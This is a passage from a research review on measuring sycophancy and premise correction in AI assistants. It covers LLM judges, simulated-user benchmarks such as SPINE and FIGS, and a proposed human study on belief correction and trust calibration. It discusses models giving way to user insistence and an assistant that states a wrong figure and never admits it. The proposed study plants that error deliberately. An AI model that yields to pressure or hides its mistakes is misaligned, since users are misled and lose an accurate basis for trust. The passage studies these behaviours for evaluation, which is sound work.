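Forty-eight replies are too few to estimate how often a judge makes rare mistakes. A better check would use a few hundred, with plenty of failures, good replies and borderline cases from every model in the comparison. The raters shouldn't know which model wrote each reply or how the judge scored it. Testers can report separately what share of the failures the judge missed and what share of the good replies it flagged, and use those rates to adjust the scores. They should repeat the check when they change the judge or test a new model, because a judge may miss more failures in replies written in a style that is new to it.

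Even an accurate judge, if asked only whether a reply challenged the premise, may pass one that gives a false reason for the challenge, or one that puts the challenge at the end of a long list of instructions, as some of GPT-5's medical replies did. Judges should also check whether the replacement fact is right and whether the user could find it quickly. Replies cut off by a length limit need their own category, since a model may seem not to have given way only because its answer was incomplete. No judge can tell from a transcript whether the user understood the correction or will remember it.

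A simulated user can respond to what the model says, which a script can't, but its designer still decides its character. In *SPINE*, for example, the user could never be persuaded. *FIGS* has separate rules for resisting pressure and for changing position in response to evidence. In one example, a team lead wants to accuse a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. The model should not agree if the team lead merely insists, but should change its view if they produce a verified message in which the colleague admits it.

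*FIGS* is less useful for estimating how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Its designers wrote two versions of each scenario and tried both on a DeepSeek model. If the model failed only one version, they kept that one. This selection makes the test demanding, but it also raises the failure rate, perhaps more for models that resemble the DeepSeek model.

With users' permission, developers can use real conversations to check how often people give evidence, repeat themselves, accept the correction or leave, and adjust the simulated users to match. They can also have people take over some of the simulated conversations and see whether the ranking of the models being tested changes. But a simulated user has no belief that can return to what it was over a month, so only tests on people can show whether a correction lasts.

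### A study that joins both sides

A combined study could give real people two tasks to do with a real assistant. In the first, participants would plan a budget for a fictional tenant, using a lease that the assistant has read. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to an assistant that gives the right rent from the start, gives a wrong one and never mentions it again, or gives a wrong one and then admits the mistake. They would have to plant the error, but doing so would give them all three groups to compare.

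The second job would concern beliefs people already hold. Participants would rate a set of harmless claims, half of them true, and then do tasks that depend on one false claim and one true claim they believe. For some participants, the assistant would handle these premises as it normally does. For the others, it would be told not to question them. Researchers could then count how often the assistant misses a false premise or wrongly challenges a true one, and observe how people object in practice and whether the assistant backs down. Everyone would receive all the corrections at the end of the study.

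A month later, participants would return for a new task without the assistant. They might advise the tenant on whether to take a £300 course, and their advice would show which rent they still had in mind. They would then rate the original claims and say what they remembered of the corrections. If people recalled the right rent but had used the wrong one in their advice, a direct test alone would have wrongly counted the correction as successful.

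The study should also measure trust calibration, meaning how closely people's trust in the assistant matches its accuracy. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a suitable method. Participants estimated an AI's accuracy from 0 to 100 before and after each trial, and the researchers recorded when participants chose to let the AI do the task. Suppose an assistant gets 80% of the figures in a document right, and a user's estimate falls from 95% to 85% after the assistant admits a mistake. The user trusts it less but is better calibrated, because the error in the estimate has shrunk from 15 points to 5. If the estimate fell to 50%, the user would be worse calibrated.

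People's choices matter more than their estimates. Researchers can subtract the share of wrong answers a user accepts from the share of right answers they accept. Someone who accepts 90% of both scores 0 because they aren't telling them apart. If they accept 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones after the admission, they score 45 points, and the admission has probably made them more careful about wrong answers. In the delegation study, participants learned after each trial whether the AI had been right, which helped separate their trust in it from their uncertainty about the task. A study of admissions should withhold this feedback until the end, because Jones and colleagues found that feedback by itself changes how readily people follow an adviser.

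None of the studies described so far combines all these measures. Costello and colleagues followed people's beliefs for two months after a debunking dialogue, but relied on what people said they believed. Sen and Lee measured both belief and trust, but each person used the chatbot only once, and everyone got a correction. They plan a longer study that will follow both over time, and also want to test how much a chatbot should say about its mistake.
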